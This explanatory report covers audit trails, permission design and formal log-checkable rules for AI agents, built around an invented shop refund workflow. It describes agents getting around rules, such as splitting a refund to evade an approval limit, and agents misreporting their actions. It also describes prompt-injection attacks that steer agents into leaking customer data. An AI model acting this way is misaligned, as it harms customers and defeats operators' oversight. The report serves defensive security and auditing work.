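# Audit trails and secure-interaction standards for AI agents on enterprise systems

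## AI agents on company systems and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools. It might search a customer database, issue a payment, edit a file or send an email. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

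When an agent moves a company's money or data, someone may later have to establish what it did. An audit log (or audit trail) is the record a company keeps so that a person who was not present can reconstruct the agent's work. A secure-interaction standard is a set of written rules on which actions, data flows, approvals and log entries a task permits or requires. The log and the standard depend on each other. If a rule requires a manager's approval but the log does not record approvals, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent followed the rule.

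### How an agent carries out a task

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. It cannot open a database or pay anyone. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it information, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. A tool call is one request by the agent to another system, such as a database query, a payment or an email.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final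 message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. The harness also usually writes the only record of those actions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found no other writer of the record in any of them.

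A workflow is a business task from start to finish, including its tool calls, refusals, retries, approvals and handovers. A run is one execution of a workflow by an agent. Because the model chooses its steps in each run, two runs of the same workflow can involve different tool calls in a different order, so a description of the workflow cannot replace a record of the run.

### The Model Context Protocol

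Many harnesses reach a company's systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connector that every new data source used to require. By July 2026, MCP's main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its current version.

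The company places an MCP server in front of each system, such as refunds or email. The harness acts as the "host" and runs a separate client for each server. Each client requests a list of its server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The harness passes this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result.

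A server also returns refusals as tool results. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, the server flags the result as an error when a call breaks a business rule. The harness should pass that result to the model so that the model can adjust and try again.

The protocol also limits what each system can see. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and servers should not be able to see into one another. The current version also has no protocol-level sessions, so a server can relate one call to the next only if a tool has issued an identifier that the model then passes back. If an agent uses a refund server and an email server, the protocol doesn't show either server that their requests belong to the same customer's case. Only the harness holds the whole run,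 and even a complete log of MCP traffic might miss part of it, because Codex, as Bolin describes it, also gives its model built-in tools and tools from OpenAI's own service.

The Model Context Protocol leaves record-keeping to whoever builds the harness. Its specification recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage for audit purposes. The July 2026 version also deprecated, without a replacement, a feature that let servers send their log messages to clients. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* advises Python developers to use Python's ordinary logging.

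### A refund as a running example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An online shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken, and the shop's ticket system opens ticket 5127. The run then goes like this:

1. The agent reads ticket 5127.
2. It opens the customer's record, which holds an email address, a payment account and past orders.
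3. It asks the refund service, citing the ticket, to pay the customer 340 euros. The service refuses, because it pays no more than 200 euros without approval.
4. It files a request in the shop's approval system, and a manager approves a refund of 340 euros to this customer.
5. It repeats the refund request with the approval attached. The service pays.
6. It emails the customer, at the address on the record, that the money is on its way.

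The shop's standard for this workflow has three rules:

- The approval rule: a refund above 200 euros needs prior approval of that amount and that payee.
- The address rule: once the agent has read the customer record, it may send messages only to the address on it. (A request in the shop's own approval system does not count as a message.)
- The ticket rule: every refund names an open ticket.

A later section puts these rules into a form that a program can check. The address rule guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email whose hidden instructions direct an agent to collect sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. A doctored support ticket could similarly direct an agent to send a customer's details to an attacker.

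The run above followed all three rules, but it could easily have broken from this path. After the refusal, the model had the error message in its prompt and was free to choose the next step. It sent a request to a manager, but it could instead have issued two refunds of 170 euros. Each would have been within the limit, and neither would have broken the approval rule as worded. A record of only completed payments would not show that a refusal came first.

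### How an audit log differs from traces, monitoring and transcripts

The reader of an audit log did not witness the events it records. The reader may be a colleague, an outside auditor or a court, perhaps a year later and during a dispute. Much of the data companies already collect about their agents is meant for other readers.

A debugging trace helps a developer find out why a run was slow or failed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces, including traces of language models. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the text of a search query and the documents it returned are "opt-in" fields, absent unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry also makes the chat history given to the model opt-in. This default is reasonable because such text may hold sensitive information. The format also allows sampling, where a system keeps only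 some of its traces. A sample is enough to find a slow service, but it can't help settle a dispute about a refund that fell outside it. The example entry for a tool call in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* includes the tool's name, its type and an identifier for the call, but not the arguments or result. A similar entry for the shop would show that the refund tool ran, but not the 340 euros or the payee. Developers can add the missing fields, and a trace that reliably holds them for every run is close to being an audit log.

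Live monitoring software tracks a run in progress and may intervene. It can also keep good records, but its purpose is to catch problems in time, and it can discard its data afterwards. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) respond to the view that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them. They argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action still needs a trace, and someone will want to know where a human override of a block came from.

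A chat transcript is the sequence of messages between user, model and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, uses "transcript" to mean the complete record of a test run, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. In the shop's case, the agent states in the step 6 email that it has paid, and the refund service's books show whether it did.

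Transcripts from everyday use can also have gaps. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted item that only OpenAI's service can use. The model's reasoning likewise appears as a readable summary beside an encrypted original. A company that wants to keep the earlier messages has to store them separately. The model may also misreport what it read or why it acted, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the harness's code, not the model, should write each log entry, in a store that the agent cannot modify.

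### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and who or what is responsible for any violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. In auditing, someone uses that evidence to reconstruct the agent's behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. The shop's auditability depends on whether the harness records the manager's approval during the run. Auditing might begin months later, when a bookkeeper queries the payment, and by then it is too late to add a field that the harness didn't record.

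Their example is an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential information. The complaint raises the questions of what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

A list of completed actions is not enough to establish even what happened. In the paper's example, a policy check could have blocked an earlier email, after which the agent changed the content and obtained a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the database query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around the policy. Establishing responsibility, as distinct from legal liability, requires a chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the service that acted, including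 any human approval.

The paper's central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, follows almost directly from these definitions. Its empirical claim, that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer the three questions with confidence, is more open to doubt. To support it, Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects with their own tool and counted security flaws as a proxy for missing evidence. They acknowledge that they examined no commercial deployments, where the questions probably matter most.

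### What an ordinary application log leaves out

The shop's refund service keeps an application log, a file of short lines that its programmers added to track how the service is running. The entry for step 5 might contain a time and the words "service account 42 updated refund", where a service account is a login that belongs to a piece of software. This entry answers only a small part of the question of what happened, and neither of the other two questions.

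It shows that some refund changed at a known time, but not the amount or the payee. The shop can probably look both up in its refund database, but that database holds the refund as it is now and may have no record of the refused request in step 3. The email is in another system's log, if it was logged at all.

The application log line doesn't show whether the agent complied with the rules. To apply the approval rule, an auditor needs the approval, its amount and payee, and proof that it came before the payment. The address rule requires knowing when the agent opened the customer record and who received each message after that, and the ticket rule requires a ticket number. If the agent attached an approval that the manager had given for a different customer, and the refund service checked only that some approval was present, the log would contain exactly the same line as it would for a valid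 approval.

Several agents and a nightly batch job may share account 42, so the account number may not show who was responsible. The log line does not identify the agent, the customer whose message started the run, or the manager. Companies have no agreed way of recording this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them.

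An investigator could try to reconstruct an agent's run from the ticket system, the approval system and the mail server, each of which may keep its own log. Unless those logs were designed to include a common identifier, the investigator can match their entries only by time. If two runs under the same account each paid a refund in the same minute, the timestamps alone will not show which approval belongs to which payment.

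## Why operators lack a definition of a secure interaction

To write its three rules, the shop had to decide that 200 euros was the limit for unapproved refunds and that reading a customer's record should restrict later emails. An operator, a company that runs agents on its own systems, can deploy an agent without making such decisions. It gives the agent a login and some tools, and relies on existing permission settings instead of defining a secure run. Those settings leave out much of what the shop's rules cover.

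### What practitioners told NIST

The main official evidence comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in spring 2025 and 87 papers. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others described a lack of standards to monitor against and trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines.

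Rao and colleagues also compared complaints about different kinds of monitoring. People who wanted to know whether a system still worked mostly asked for better methods, while those who wanted to know whether it complied with laws, standards and guidelines were mostly unsure what to look for. An operator checking an agent against rules has the same problem. Another barrier the report lists is that monitoring depends heavily on the use case. If so, one definition for all agents would be of little use to the shop, since a correct refund has little in common with a correct change to a program.

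The workshops covered AI systems in general. The quotations come from notes of anonymous remarks, and show that practitioners see a gap but not how many companies have one.

In January 2026 the same centre asked the public about the security of agents in particular. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, published in May as NIST AI 800-5. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. They asked the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

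*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarises more than 80 filings. It names three respondents that called logging standards underdeveloped: the Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the incident definitions in US federal security law and NIST guidance do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If a shop's agent pays the wrong customer using its own valid login, nobody has broken in, and staff may not know whether to report a security incident or a bookkeeping error. The respondents were self-selected, and many of the companies among them sell the controls they recommend.

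### Permitted calls can add up to harm

Access control usually checks one request at a time, so the shop's refund service would have let the agent split the 340 euros into two payments. The address rule is hard to enforce for a similar reason. The agent is allowed to read customer records and send emails, but no single server handles both, so none can detect an agent that combines the two to send a customer's details to a stranger.

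*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes how a chain of permissions can create a risk that reviewers miss when they check each permission separately, because each one may look innocuous. It also describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for someone else. Suppose the shop added a second agent to clear routine approval requests for the manager. Neither agent could both approve and pay a refund alone, but the new agent could approve one and the support agent could then pay it without any person checking.

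Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured how much is missed by rules that check one call at a time. Their system, built mostly at Google, uses a language model to write a policy for each task, then checks every tool call against that policy and the earlier calls. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any sequence of calls the policy allowed would complete the attack. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 62 to 85% of attacks, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools. On AgentDojo, they ruled out 93 to 95%. The researchers were testing their own system, but the comparison with tool lists supports the point about sequences. A tool list would do little to protect the shop from refund fraud, because honest and fraudulent refunds use the same tools.

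Circumstances can also change between calls, and checking the first request would not prevent the mistakes that result. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their research survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a withdrawn approval may invalidate an action that is already waiting, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. The shop's manager might cancel the approval just after step 4. Or the refund service might pay at step 5 but fail to confirm it, so the agent asks again and the customer receives 680 euros.

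The shop could stop split refunds by having the refund service add up all payments on a ticket. This is ordinary programming, but somebody has to notice the need for it, and writing permission settings for single calls doesn't prompt anyone to think about totals or the order of calls.

### Operators set permissions before they know the task

Security teams normally limit software by least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is easier for an ordinary app than for an agent. An app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions at installation, and a reviewer can check the code to see why each is needed. A general-purpose agent has only a task description in everyday language, which may change during the task. Tiffany and colleagues give the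 example of a tool that sends money, which an agent needs when a user asks it to refund someone but should not use when the user asks for a summary of an inbox. A fixed policy must either allow the tool in both cases or forbid it in both.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how operators choose between giving an agent too much access and interrupting its work with permission requests. The paper also cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

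This difficulty is smaller for the shop than for the maker of a personal assistant, because the refund agent does one job with five tools, which the shop can list before the agent handles its first ticket. Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit single-purpose agents.

The shop still cannot know everything beforehand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into several levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the values in the call, the data that comes back, and the authority passed to any sub-agent. At deployment, the shop can choose the tools and decide, for example, that the agent needs a customer's email address but not their date of birth. It learns the amount and payee of a refund only during the run. A usable rule therefore has to refer to values that the run will supply, such as "the payee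 named in the approval".

### The same call can be safe or unsafe

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argued in *Contextual Agent Security* that nobody can judge whether an action is safe without knowing its context. Deleting an email may be routine tidying or a serious loss, depending on what the email contains and why someone wants it deleted.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, tested the idea on AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks of attacks against agents. The benchmarks contain 45 injected tasks, which are actions an attacker tries to make the agent perform. For every task, one author found an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would request the same thing. In one task, the agent transfers $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000. A customer with a daily transfer limit might request the same transfers to move a down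 payment.

A plausible story is a weak test, and one person wrote all 45, so the result does not show how often a real system would confuse the two situations. It does support the narrower claim that the content of a call is not enough to tell whether the call is secure. In the shop's split refund, for example, two payments of 170 euros get around the approval rule if they are for one coffee machine, but they are correct if the customer returned two items at 170 euros each.

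Whether an email is allowed also depends on what the agent has already read. The agent could email the manufacturer about a known fault before opening the customer's record, but the same email would break the address rule after step 2, even if it contained nothing about the customer. The rule is this strict because a program can easily check the recipient and the order of events but cannot reliably judge whether a message reveals private information.

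Siu and colleagues propose four questions for every step:

- Did the command come from someone with the authority to give it?
- Is the agent's overall objective one that an authorised person approved?
- Does this action serve that objective?
- Does information stay within the boundaries set for it?

The first question is awkward for the shop because the customer is an outsider whose message is also the legitimate reason for the run. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source that may authorise one. The agent can learn from the ticket that the machine arrived broken and get an address from the customer record, but only the manager can approve 340 euros. The shop has to decide whether each source the agent reads may authorise a decision or only influence it.

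Siu and colleagues present their four properties as testable by auditors. They also acknowledge that distinguishing a changed objective from a single misplaced action requires a model of what the agent intends. A log does not contain intentions, so an operator would still have to translate the properties into rules about amounts, recipients and approvals.

### Each party controls only part of the system

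Whether a run is secure depends on the company that trains the model, the company that runs the agent, the suppliers of its tools and the person who uses it. In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility. It says model developers should anticipate how customers will use their models and defend against prompt injection. Deployers should isolate the agent, limit its access, watch for unusual behaviour and, "where appropriate", keep audit logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to grant it.

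The brief also lists providers of tools and harnesses and describes what they supply, but it gives them no security task, even though the harness usually writes the log. The Forum represents model developers, who have an interest in where the duties fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work differently. It recommends that agent builders limit permissions to the current task and check tool access before each action, that deployers decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and that cloud platforms supply isolated environments.

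Under either division, the shop may need a rule that nobody knows enough to write. The model developer doesn't know about the 200-euro limit. The refund service's supplier knows the limit but cannot see the emails. The harness supplier sees the whole run but doesn't know which messages the shop considers acceptable. Only the shop can combine this information, and inside the shop it is split among several teams. Finance set the limit, the support team knows what tickets look like, developers wrote the approval check, and security manages the agent's login.

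### Two surveys of companies

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published two online surveys of IT and security professionals in 2026. A company that sells identity software paid for each survey and helped write the questions.

Baron (2026) reports on the second survey, which the alliance carried out for Aembit in January 2026 with 228 responses. When asked which team was mainly responsible for how agents log in and gain access, 28% of respondents named security, 21% named development or engineering, and 19% named IT. Only 9% named their identity and access team, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. These figures describe differences between companies, so they do not show that every company is confused. Baron notes that spreading responsibility does not in itself indicate immaturity. But 63% agreed that teams in their organisation described agents inconsistently,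 and 15% did not know who was accountable when an agent did something unintended.

Many agents also lack their own identity. Among respondents, who could give more than one answer, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, like account 42 at the shop, and 31% said their agents ran under a human user's identity.

The survey's best-known figure, used in the headline of Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), is the 68% of respondents who did not say they could distinguish agent from human activity "very clearly". Some of them may be able to do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

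The earlier survey asked about tracing in more detail. It ran in September and October 2025 for Strata Identity and drew 285 responses, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the announcement of the results. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the figures:

| Can the organisation reliably trace agent actions to a human or system? | Share of respondents |
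|---|---|
| In all environments | 28% |
| In some environments | 46% |
| Not at all | 9% |
| Unsure | 16% |

In the same survey, 45% of respondents had end-to-end tracing of sessions and 43% had "context-aware audit logging", a term the article does not define. Another 19% had none of these controls. Most respondents (84%) doubted that they would pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

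The 28% who said they could trace actions everywhere are close to the 25% who strongly agreed in the other survey, which suggests that roughly a quarter of respondents are confident about tracing. Both figures are self-assessments that nobody checked against logs. Neither write-up describes a random sample, and both sponsors gain if companies believe they have an identity problem. The figures are also about a year old. Because they cover identity and tracing, they are only indirect evidence of how many companies have defined a secure run, but they do suggest that many companies could not check such a definition if they had one.

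### Whether established principles are enough

Many security specialists doubt that agents need a new definition. Wallsten and Lam found that the most common position in the NIST filings was to extend existing frameworks. Supporters, including Amazon and Microsoft, want to add supplements for agents to documents such as SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Even Siu and colleagues, who call for a redefinition, think the old concepts are right but that developers apply them to agents badly.

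This view has a good answer to the problem of unknown tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The evaluation found this feasible but noted that obstacles to deployment remain. For ticket 5127, the shop could give the agent access to only one customer's record.

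The shop would need to be careful about which text it used to set permissions, because the customer writes the ticket. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may obtain broader permissions than intended. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this by showing their policy-writing model only the user's request and the tool documentation, assuming the user is trustworthy. The shop cannot assume that about its customers, so it would do better to derive permissions from the ticket number and the attached account rather than from the message. The Frontier Model Forum still considers permissions that appear and expire with each task an open research question, partly because they make recurring jobs less convenient.

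Established ideas also partly handle sequences and context. Computer scientists have studied how to control information flow since the 1970s, and Zhou and Zhang describe several newer systems that check a call against the history of a run. With a record of earlier calls, the shop could enforce the address rule without any new principle.

The principles do not specify what the rules should be. Under least privilege, the shop should grant no more access than a refund requires, but that does not settle whether two refunds on one ticket count as one, or whether a customer may ask for the money on a different card. Those are business decisions, and a longer list of controls does not determine which team at the shop should make them.

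Another objection is that agents are changing too fast to set a standard now. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". For example, a logging standard built on the Model Context Protocol's server log messages would already need rewriting, because those messages are now deprecated. Wallsten and Lam argue that if NIST endorses one company's design for agent identity, every competitor must build to it, and that even a voluntary standard can become the test applied in negligence cases, government contracts and insurance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the trade group TechNet asked for guidance developed step by step and tested in practice.

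These reasons for caution about shared technical formats apply less to an operator's own rules. The approval rule mentions an amount, a payee and an approval, none of which depends on the model or the protocol, so the shop could apply it unchanged to a human employee. The shop will need to revise the rule as it learns how agents get around it, starting with the wording that lets two refunds of 170 euros through.

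## Writing security rules that a log can decide

The shop's three refund rules are precise enough for a manager to follow, but not for a program. The phrase "prior approval of that amount and that payee" does not specify which log entry counts as an approval, or what an auditor should conclude when that entry is incomplete. The shop has to settle both points before the agent starts work, because they determine what the harness must record.

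### From a workflow to a written standard

The shop can write its standard in six steps:

1. List every action in the workflow. The refund agent reads tickets, opens customer records, requests approvals, requests refunds and sends emails. Most rules will concern refunds and emails, which reach people outside the shop and are hard to take back.
2. Classify the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a common scheme in which every item is either public or secret. A finer scheme lists who may read each item. Under one policy in *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a command-line shell for agents, data may leave the system only if every recipient may read it. The readers of a customer record would be that customer and the support team.
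3. Mark untrusted inputs, meaning anything an outsider could have written. The ticket text is untrusted, and so are parts of the customer record, such as a delivery note that the customer typed. The manager's decision is trusted.
4. State the forbidden sequences. At the shop, the agent may not open a customer record and then email anyone else.
5. State the required approvals. For each one, the standard gives the action, the limit, who may approve, and which values in the approval must match the action.
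6. Work out which log fields each rule needs, by asking which recorded value would settle each part of the rule.

Rules that forbid a sequence of actions usually involve a trade-off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example rule: an agent whose latest input is untrusted may not read confidential data until the user confirms. The refund agent reads an untrusted ticket and then opens a confidential record in every run, so under this rule a person would have to confirm the read for every ticket. The shop's address rule instead allows the read and restricts the emails that follow.

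For the three refund rules, the last step gives this list:

| Rule | Fields the log needs, besides the order of events |
|---|---|
| Approval rule | Each refund request: amount, payee, outcome. Each approval: decision, approved amount, approved payee |
| Address rule | Each opened customer record: the address on it. Each message: recipient |
| Ticket rule | Each refund request: ticket number, ticket status at that moment, outcome |

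The outcome and the ticket status are easy to overlook. The refund service refused the 340-euro request, but without the outcome, a program would treat it as an unapproved refund. The status matters because a ticket can close after the agent reads it but before the service pays.

### Comply, violate or undecidable

Nian and colleagues call a rule structural if a program can check it against the log. Such a rule is a function π that takes a log L and returns comply, violate or undecidable. "Undecidable" means that no further work on the same log will produce an answer.

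Each rule has a set of required fields, F, and a set of evidence steps, S, which are the steps of the run whose recorded fields could help decide the rule. For the approval rule, F contains the fields in the table's first row, and S contains the refund requests and approvals.

By Proposition 1 of their paper, π(L) is undecidable if S is not empty and some field f in F is missing from the log's record of every step in S.

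The proof starts from the set of all fields that the log preserves across the evidence steps. A program can decide the rule only if this set contains every field in F. But f is missing from the record of each step, so it is missing from the set too, and the program cannot decide the rule. Recording a million more events would not change this result if none of them supplied f.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but in practice it means that one omission in the log's design can make a rule impossible to check in any run. If the refunded amount and the approved amount are both called "amount", a quick check will find that field in the refund entries and miss that the approval entries lack it. The approved amount therefore needs its own name.

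Taken literally, the proposition is sometimes too strict, because it gives each rule one fixed set of required fields. A refund of 150 euros needs no approval, so a program can pass it without knowing any approved amount. The proposition can also be too lenient. If a log holds two approvals and only one includes an amount, the field appears in the evidence, but a program still can't decide a refund that depends on the other approval. The shop should therefore check the required fields separately for each refund.

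To measure how much of a standard a log can settle, Nian and colleagues define the structural policy decidability rate:

decidability rate = (rules with the verdict comply or violate) ÷ (all rules)

The rate measures the log rather than the agent's conduct, so a run that clearly broke all three refund rules would score 1. An operator with no rules also scores 1 by convention, so the figure means little without the list of rules. The rate also counts every rule equally, so a company could raise its score by adding trivial ones.

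### The refund rules in logical form

In the rules below, "x < y" means x comes before y in the log. A paid refund is a request the service carried out, and an approval is a request the manager granted.

```
Approval rule:
  for every paid refund p with amount(p) > 200,
  there is an approval a with a < p,
  approved_amount(a) = amount(p) and approved_payee(a) = payee(p)

Address rule:
  for every opened customer record c and every sent message m,
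  if c < m then recipient(m) = address(c)

Ticket rule:
  for every paid refund p,
  ticket(p) is not empty and ticket_status(p) = open
```

A complete log of the example run would contain these entries, where A stands for the customer's email address and P for the customer's payment account:

| Position | Event | Recorded fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket read | ticket 5127 |
| 2 | Customer record opened | address A, account P |
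| 3 | Refund refused | 340 euros, payee P, ticket 5127, status open |
| 4 | Approval granted | approved amount 340 euros, approved payee P |
| 5 | Refund paid | 340 euros, payee P, ticket 5127, status open |
| 6 | Message sent | recipient A |

The only paid refund, at position 5, exceeds 200 euros. The approval at position 4 precedes it and matches its amount and payee, so the run complies with the approval rule. The agent opened the customer record at position 2 and sent one message after that, to the address on the record, so the run complies with the address rule. Ticket 5127 was open when the service paid, so the run complies with the ticket rule. The decidability rate is 3 out of 3.

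Now suppose the harness recorded the approval at position 4 with its payee but without its amount. The program can still confirm that the manager approved some refund to P before the shop paid P 340 euros. The manager may have approved 340 euros, in which case the run complied, or 240 euros, in which case it did not. The log is consistent with both, so the approval rule is undecidable. The other two rules do not use the approved amount and still return comply, which makes the rate 2 out of 3.

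Many rule systems cannot return "undecidable" when the log lacks a required fact. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, FORGE, whose rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One example rule denies a protected action if no approval is present: `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`. Datalog treats any fact that it cannot derive as false. While the agent is running, this is a safe default for approvals, since a payment without a recorded approval does not go ahead. In an audit, the same default would report a violation whenever the harness had failed to record an approval. A rule against sending out secret data could instead miss a violation, because the program would treat data without the label "secret" as harmless. An auditor who uses such a language should first check that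 the required fields are present, and return "undecidable" if they are not.

Writing the rules out also makes it easier to find their gaps. The approval rule still permits two refunds of 170 euros for one coffee machine. It also lets the agent use one approval twice, because a second payment of 340 euros would match the same earlier approval. The shop can close both gaps by replacing the amount of a refund with a running total:

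```
total(p) = the sum of all refunds paid on ticket(p), up to and including p
```

If total(p) exceeds 200 euros, the revised rule requires an earlier approval for exactly that total and payee. The second payment of 170 euros brings the total to 340 and now needs approval. A duplicate payment of 340 brings it to 680, which nobody approved. The revised rule needs no new fields, but the program must find every refund on the ticket, including those from other runs. One drawback is that a customer who properly returns two items at 170 euros each must now wait for the manager. A customer could also still open two tickets for one machine, so the shop might prefer to total refunds by order number.

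### Permissions and triggers for individual calls

Several research systems enforce rules like these during a run. In one of them, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a particular tool, depending on the values in the call. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an explanation and can try something else.

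A language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then checks each proposal with a solver, a program that determines whether one logical condition implies another. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, it takes effect automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of changes were expansions.

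Progent could enforce the shop's address rule by restricting the email tool to the customer's address as soon as the agent had opened the record. But the solver checks only that permissions shrink. If the tool could previously write to anyone, a manipulated model could restrict it to an attacker's address, and the solver would accept the change. The shop's own code should therefore copy the address from the record. An auditor would also need to know which version of the policy applied to each call.

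*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule by a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The shop's rule would pause any refund above 200 euros that lacked a matching approval and ask the manager. A response can also stop the agent, substitute another action or make the model re-examine its plan. In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

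Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For household robots, about 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. A model's draft may save the shop some work, but someone still has to look for the cases it left out.

Enforcing a rule does not by itself produce an audit log. Nian and colleagues point out that AgentSpec keeps a run's history in memory but does not store a durable record. If the shop used it, AgentSpec might block every improper refund without leaving a record for an auditor to check.

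### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from 2025, bases its rules on the origin of each value. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL converts the user's command into a program in a restricted, Python-like language. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security policy. The model that plans the work does not receive untrusted data, so instructions hidden in a ticket cannot change the plan.

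This means the shop could replace the comparison of two addresses with a rule that the recipient of every email must come from the customer record. The interpreter would then block an address that came from the ticket text, even if the agent had a plausible reason for using it. An auditor could check this rule later only if the log recorded the origin of each value. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes such a log, which records each refusal with the labels that caused it.

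Like Sapien, CaMeL assumes the initial command is trustworthy, so the shop itself would have to issue a command such as "handle ticket 5127" to start it.

CaMeL's protection depends on how completely it tracks data flows. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested three versions, one of which did not track them. With ordinary tracking and explicit policies, 23.1% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded against the strict version, which also tracks indirect influence, such as untrusted text determining which step the program takes next. The paper cautions that complete policies are much harder to define in real deployments than in a test.

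### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to fetch private data and send it out. Willison argues that people who combine tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding this combination, because models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from an attacker's.

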